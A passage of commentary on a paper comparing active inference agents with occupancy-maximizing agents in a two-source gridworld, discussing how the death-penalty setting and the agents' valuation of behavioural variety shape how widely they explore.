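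The contrast comes partly from the settings. The paper assigns a score of 100 to death, although the agents' stated preferences imply about 1,382. With the higher figure, active inference agents live longer and use even less of the grid. With a score of zero, many of them treat starvation as an improvement.

Staying in one corner is also not clearly a mistake here, since the two sources are identical and the agent survives very well. The occupancy agents roam because they value variety in their own behaviour, and they would have the same reason to roam if they knew everything about both sources. The experiment therefore measures how widely the agents move rather than how well they find better options. According to the paper, active inference agents should explore more broadly in environments where uncertainty is spread over many hidden variables. Even on this grid, a bonus that kept growing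 while a source went unvisited would eventually send the agent to the other corner, just as the upper confidence bound sends the rat back to the right arm.
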